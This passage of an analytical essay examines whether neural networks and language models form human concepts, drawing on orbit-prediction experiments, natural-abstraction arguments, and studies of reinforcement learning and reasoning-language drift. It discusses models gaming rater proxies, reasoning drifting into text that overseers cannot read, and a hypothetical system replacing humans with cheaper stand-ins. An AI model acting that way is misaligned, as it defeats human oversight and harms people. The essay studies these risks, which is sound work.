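similarity = −average over the copies of (answer to i − answer to j)².

The researchers compared these similarities with those of a model given the true state. They used 2,000 inputs and sorted pairs of them into 20 groups by how similar that model's answers were. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The paper plots this result but doesn't summarize it in a single score.

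The paper gives scores for simpler systems, with 1 meaning perfect and 0 uninformative. In one system, an object moves along a line of five positions. A transformer trained on its moves always chose a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end in the same position alike, and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, all five designs tested tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense for networks trained only to predict moves, since that task requires no other distinctions.

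Language models have an advantage here, because they were trained on text about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the force values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. The test was small and the models are now old, but the result suggests that learning a concept from human text doesn't ensure that a model will apply it to unlabelled data.

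### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues probed the published network, they could recover only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud, which makes distance hard to calculate, let alone force.

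They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. Predictions improved, but a network given 100 earlier positions still did not represent force precisely. It had learned the size and shape of each ellipse, as in Kepler's description of planetary motion. When the researchers limited it to two positions, it represented force instead.

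| Positions available | Variation in force that a probe explained | Variation in ellipse measurements that a probe explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

A standard approximation shows why. If x(t) is the planet's position, a(t) its acceleration and Δ a short time step, then

x(t + Δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δ) + a(t)Δ².

A network given the last two positions needs only the acceleration, which is the gravitational force per unit of mass, to predict the next one. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The longer history also gave better predictions, so a researcher who chose the most accurate network would have ended up with Kepler's description rather than Newton's.

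Kepler's ellipses are also a human concept, so the network with the longer history did learn a concept that humans share, though not the one the researchers were looking for. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this to how people predict a ball's path without calculating forces, and concludes that "world models are not unique". Liu suggests training on more varied motion, because a purely geometric method fails for chaotic systems.

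Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of inductive bias, so we don't know whether their force-based network would pass it. They also made the problem easier by using one planet, a star of fixed mass and a single time interval.

Their probes also can't show whether the network uses force to make predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and found that a probe could read the energy from the network's activity almost perfectly. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded energy with its value from another state. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, so the network was not using the encoded energy to predict the next state. When they trained a new output on the same activity to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97. A network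 that predicted orbits gave a similar result, with correlations of −0.02 for the next state and 0.39 for an output that depended on energy.

Other recent work also distinguishes accurate prediction from physical understanding. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much in a generative network's trajectories as in the true ones. The ratio is so large partly because the true energy hardly varies. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels recovered Kepler's relation between an orbit's frequency and its size, with an exponent of −1.4991 instead of −1.5. But any network that predicts orbits accurately has to get their frequencies right, so this is not evidence that the network represents gravity.

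### Preferences that people build in

In these experiments, training networks without human-made data did not ensure that they learned human concepts. Networks could predict well using several different descriptions, and they usually came closer to the physicist's variables because researchers had built in a preference, such as one for steady change, smoothness or reliance on the recent past. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a more direct method, which trains a network to predict force, energy and angular momentum alongside the next position. If such a network represents force, the obvious explanation is that people trained it to predict force.

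The abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* argues that the law is "impossible to learn" without simple preferences, and that these need to contain little knowledge of the law. The experiments show only that certain transformers did not learn it. The preferences also contain more knowledge than they may seem to. Liu and colleagues kept only two of the 100 positions because Newton's equation relates force to acceleration, and two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the force is known. Someone who did not already know this would have had little reason to discard the other 98, especially since doing so made the predictions worse.

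A realist can reply that these preferences match how physical systems behave. A pendulum's next movement depends on its present state, not on where it was an hour ago. A learner that had to predict many kinds of motion might therefore develop the same preference without a designer's help.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on mechanics problems. As the number of physical systems increased, the networks tended to converge on the same theory, though they sometimes split into groups. On textbook problems, they settled on one of two standard formulations of mechanics: the Hamiltonian, which uses positions and momenta, or the Lagrangian, which uses positions and velocities. Only the Lagrangian extended to less standard problems. But the researchers had based the networks' design on these two formulations, so the experiment doesn't show that training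 on varied motion would lead a general-purpose network to either.

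## Would shared concepts survive a change in training?

Networks that learned mechanics without human-made data did not reliably arrive at the variables physicists use. This matters because developers may rely less on human text in the future than they do now. If language models share our concepts because they learned from our writing, a system that learned some other way might have concepts that people don't recognise. People would then find it harder to tell the system what they want or to check its plans.

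### Four combinations

A shared concept may reflect a natural division in the world or come only from human data, and future training may keep or drop human data. This gives four combinations.

| | Training keeps human data | Training drops human data |
|---|---|---|
| The concept follows a natural joint | Systems keep it | Systems find it again if their tasks require it |
| The concept comes only from human data | Systems keep it while the data has enough influence | Systems lose it or never form it |

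We should expect systems to lack a concept only if it comes solely from human data and developers stop using such data. Suppose the first condition has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3. If they are independent, the probability of losing the concept is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Someone who was sure that developers would keep using human data would put this probability at zero, wherever they thought the concept came from. A forecast that AI will stay understandable can therefore depend mostly on assumptions about how companies will train it.

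Even if the world has natural joints, a model trained without human data might not learn human concepts, because a learner can pass over a useful concept that its task doesn't require, as the orbit network did with force. Very capable systems might also agree with one another on a more accurate way of dividing up the world than ours. In that case, they would have found natural joints, but people would not recognise them.

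### Natural abstractions and AI risk

Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a system trained only to predict the world might represent human values in a form that is easy to pick out. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it marks out a tree. Neural networks, however, often have a single unit or direction of activity for trees. Wentworth thought this was because networks can't track every molecule, so they need short summaries, and "tree" is a natural one. On this view, "human" is also a natural summary, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply.

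A developer would still have to make the system act on those values, which means training it on some record of what people want. Any such record is a proxy, so if raters approve of answers that merely look correct, a system can do well by learning what raters approve of. Wentworth hoped that a system would find it easier to use the concept of human values it already had. This requires a record good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to work out how the raters behave. Wentworth concedes that there may be no such record. He gives this step a 10–20% chance if the first one succeeds, and the whole path about 10%.

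The trees are weak evidence for the first step, because image networks at the time learned mostly from photographs that people had taken.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI safety researcher who expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless something prevents it. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis, and that this explains most of their disagreement. If human concepts can't be translated faithfully into an AI system's own concepts, people can't rely on the system to interpret their instructions as intended, and researchers can't reliably read its plans. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that case, but sees only a 10–20% chance of the hypothesis being false.

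In the comments, Yudkowsky replies that more of the disagreement is about whether training can make a system pursue a human concept, even if the system has a usable version of it. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can. Wentworth shares this doubt and hopes for other methods. Neither thinks shared concepts would be enough to make AI safe.

### Predicting people without thinking like them

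Yudkowsky wrote that "Nobody knows what the hell GPT-3 is thinking" and that its contents were probably alien. This could be true even of a network trained on human writing, because predicting what people write is a different task from thinking as they do. One commenter on Wentworth's post compares a language model to an actor, who can play a murderer well without feeling any urge to kill. Similarly, a zoologist can predict which animals a toddler will call "dog" without using the toddler's category to think about animals.

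The zoologist still needs to represent the toddler's category somehow, and a language model needs to represent ours. The model might share our concepts *only* because they help to predict our writing. If so, a system trained to predict something else, such as the weather, would not need to form them.

For ordinary use of today's models, I think it doesn't matter why they share human concepts, as long as human data remains the base of training. Someone who asks a system for an honest summary needs it to represent honesty roughly as people do, whether or not that concept matches a division that exists independently of people. This gives no assurance about systems trained on something else, and a concept that is good enough for predicting text may still be wrong in cases that writers rarely discuss.

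Another commenter points out that a system with wholly alien concepts couldn't understand our scientific books or equations, so it would have to rediscover electrons through slow experiments. This gives developers a strong incentive to keep human text, and makes it less likely that a very capable system would be unable to represent our concepts at all. But a system could learn to read our books and still plan using its own concepts, as the zoologist does when thinking about animals.

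### The move away from human data

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict a very large amount of text. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a reward for success and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. The model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, but no person has to judge the reasoning or supply an example of it.

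Developers also use synthetic data, which is training data generated by a computer. For example, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, needed worked solutions to mathematics problems that came with only final answers. They asked the language model DeepSeek R1 for up to 16 solutions to each problem and kept one that reached the correct answer, which gave them solutions for 96% of the problems. DeepSeek R1 had itself learned from human text, so its solutions carry human concepts indirectly. Checking the answers adds some information that doesn't come from imitating people, but it affects which solutions are kept more than the terms they are written in.

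In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond human knowledge. They also argue that an improving system will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. They propose systems that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Their example of a first step is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, about a thousand for each human proof, by working with a proof checker.

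Silver and Sutton expect that moving away from human data will change how AI systems reason, because human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. They also worry that systems trained on human data would inherit our mistakes. For example, a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to do better. They acknowledge that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret.

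Their proposal would still involve human concepts in other ways. They suggest rewards based on measurable results, including profit, exam results and "likes", which all depend on human institutions. They also want users to guide the choice of reward, and systems to notice when their behaviour causes people distress. A system can't notice distress without something close to our concept of it, though it could learn this concept by observing people. Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of its experience.

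Both researchers started companies to pursue these ideas. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 and had hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues by September (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe the goal as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

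Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, co-founders of the new company, Oak Lab, consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from the world itself. These plans are not yet evidence about which concepts such systems would form.

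### Does reinforcement learning change a model's representations?

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is already common, so researchers can measure its effects. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of a language model on a new task, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers). They then compared the trained models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. They measured similarity with the same combination of CKA and shared neighbours that Edamadaka and colleagues used for models of matter. Among models that did about equally well on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

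Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives. Let p(y) be the original probability of answer y, and p(S) the total probability of all correct answers. If training kept only the correct answers and changed nothing else, the new probabilities would be

q(y) = p(y) / p(S) for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution is the closest to the original of all those that are always correct, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning leads to the closest solution the network can express. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can write a correct answer in plain English or in an odd shorthand.

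| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain English | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Correct, shorthand | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original | – | 1.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

Plain English is three times as common as shorthand among correct answers both before and after reinforcement learning. But staying as close as possible to the original model doesn't always preserve ordinary language. On a very hard task, the original model might answer correctly in plain English one time in 1,000 and in shorthand three times. The same formula gives 0.25 for plain English and 0.75 for shorthand, so the trained model usually answers in shorthand, which the original model hardly ever used.

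Two other papers found similar stability during reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) compared three language models before and after mid-training (an additional stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning), and again after reinforcement learning. On 200 prompts from each of three sources, nearly all the change in CKA happened during mid-training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) examined the directions of activity that represent concepts relevant to AI safety. Supervised fine-tuning changed how well the model separated these concepts, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards tended to preserve the separation.

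All three compare a model with its earlier self, whereas we want to know how it compares with people. Suppose the similarities between inputs in the original model have a correlation of 0.5 with human judgements and 0.94 with those in the retrained model. For ordinary correlations, the retrained model's correlation with people must then lie within

0.5 × 0.94 ± √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.94²)],

which is anywhere from 0.17 to 0.77. A small change from the original could therefore make the model much less humanlike or noticeably more so. Wikipedia paragraphs are also a poor place to look for new concepts, because a model that had developed one for a difficult proof might represent an article about a village exactly as before.

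The evidence on human similarity is thin. A direct test would be to give a model Muttenthaler and colleagues' odd-one-out questions before and after a long run of reinforcement learning, and each time compare the similarities between its internal representations with people's answers.

### Does it change the words that models reason in?

Researchers can also read what a model writes while it works on a problem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why reinforcement learning might change this text. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the expected reward is the average over questions of

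Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

where π gives the model's probabilities and the sum runs over every possible reasoning text z. Only the answer earns a reward, so a model loses nothing by replacing clear reasoning with gibberish that leads to the correct answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training sets no limit on how far the text can move from human language. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the examples stay fixed. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' results, since a model that imitates human examples can move a long way from its original state while staying close to human language.

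The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, running each method five times per model. They then cut each piece of reasoning short at ten different points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. They counted the reasoning as legible if the guesses matched the answer the trained model went on to give. The table gives the area between the two methods' legibility curves. A negative number means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

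| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Legibility, best versions | Legibility, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma (1 billion) | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen (1.5 billion) | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that reinforcement learning changes a model's language when the task is new to it, which fits the very hard task above. For both Llama and Gemma, copies trained in separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than fine-tuned copies were. If this holds for larger models, one copy might be unable to check another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same problems.

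However, this result comes from one dataset and three small models, and Qwen may differ from the other two in ways besides its initial skill. The comparison models had been fine-tuned to imitate clearly annotated solutions, which could have made their text clearer and caused part of the gap. The readers were also small language models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, some by whether a person can follow the text and others by whether a weaker checker can catch bad answers.

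Larger models have reportedly produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller cite findings that DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese, and that penalizing this made its reasoning more readable but its answers worse. Bilingual people also mix languages, so this may not be a move away from human usage. Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose (2025), who found that leading models sometimes write illegible passages and that removing these considerably harms performance, so the passages must be useful to the model even though people can't read them.

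Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it counts the final answers as part of the language, and people sometimes give wrong answers. If people are wrong 10% of the time, every thousandfold cut in a model's chance of being wrong adds about one bit to its measured drift, even if it writes perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the answers alone could produce the drift in their theorem. They reply that if the reasoning people write for a hard problem usually leads to a wrong answer, a model that writes the same words and gets the right answer must be using them differently.

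Unusual words don't always indicate unusual concepts, either. One of their examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. The jargon annoys users, but anyone who works with shared code has the concept. A model could also keep using ordinary words for concepts that have changed, which would be much harder to notice.

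### Three kinds of robustness

When people ask whether a concept is robust, they may mean any of three things.

- Robustness to new inputs. The system stays the same but meets unfamiliar cases. A concept of *chair* is robust in this sense if it still works for a chair made of ice.
- Robustness to strong optimisation. Someone, or the system itself, searches for whatever scores highest on the concept, and the search finds its mistakes. KataGo's failure on rings is an example.
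- Robustness to a change of training source. Developers train a system on different data, and it forms the concept anyway.

Strong optimisation can cause failures even when no opponent is looking for them. Suppose a system rates a million possible plans, of which people would consider 100 excellent. It recognises 90 of these but also rates 1,000 bad plans as excellent. It makes only 1,010 mistakes, so its ratings agree with people's on 99.9% of the plans. But if it picks a plan at random from those it rates excellent, the chance that people would agree is 90/1,090, or about 8%. Choosing the plan with the highest rating could be worse still if the bad plans were rated highly because of a flaw in the system's concept of an excellent plan.

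Wentworth's account of how AI could go wrong if natural abstraction fails depends on this kind of search. A system whose goal is based on its own approximate concept of "humans" may behave well for a while, then replace us with something that also fits the concept but takes fewer resources.

If a concept matches a natural division in the world, that is mainly a reason to expect it to survive a change of training source. KataGo learned roughly which groups of stones are alive without human games, but an attacker could still defeat it. Conversely, a text-trained model could have a concept of *wedding* that withstands every attempt to fool it, while a system that had never encountered people would not have the concept at all. The reinforcement learning measurements involve a milder change of source, because the model keeps most of what it learned from text.

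### Physical objects and human interests

In the reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky says it would be no surprise to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an advanced AI, because the concept helps any mind predict the natural world. Yudkowsky expects less overlap with human concepts about what one can do with things, and the least with *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, whether a proof is *easy to understand* depends on the reader, and a system that doesn't experience effort might sort proofs differently. In the same discussion, a commenter lists *apple*, *gluon* and *marriage* as non-reflective concepts.

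Concepts of physical objects such as cups should therefore survive a change of training source fairly well, and the network trained on BabyView learned to pick out such objects without labels. But this applies only if the system has to deal with objects of about that size. A system that only managed electricity prices might never need a concept of cups.

A concept can depend on people without being reflective. *Marriage* has no counterpart in physics, but it would help a system predict house sales or tax returns. One commenter extends this point to human values. People act on their values, so an efficient model of people will probably represent those values, and such a model would be useful to any system that has to predict people. The commenter adds that there is little reason to expect the system's own goals to resemble those values.

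Wentworth replies that many human values are reflective, since people care about whether they are happy, in pain, or in control of their futures. Another commenter doubts that this is an obstacle, because we could learn what an alien species finds easy or valuable by studying it, without feeling the same way. I find this a convincing argument that an AI could learn our values from outside. Whether it would learn them precisely enough depends on what its training rewards.

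In Silver and Sutton's example, a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, and the system turns this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. A system trained without human text would learn a concept of fitness that fits these three measurements. If depression made someone sleep eleven hours a night, the system might count them as well rested, whereas most people would recognise that something was wrong. Silver and Sutton would let the user report dissatisfaction, and the system would adjust the reward. That could correct the mistake, but the system would then be relying on human data again, in the form of the user's judgement.
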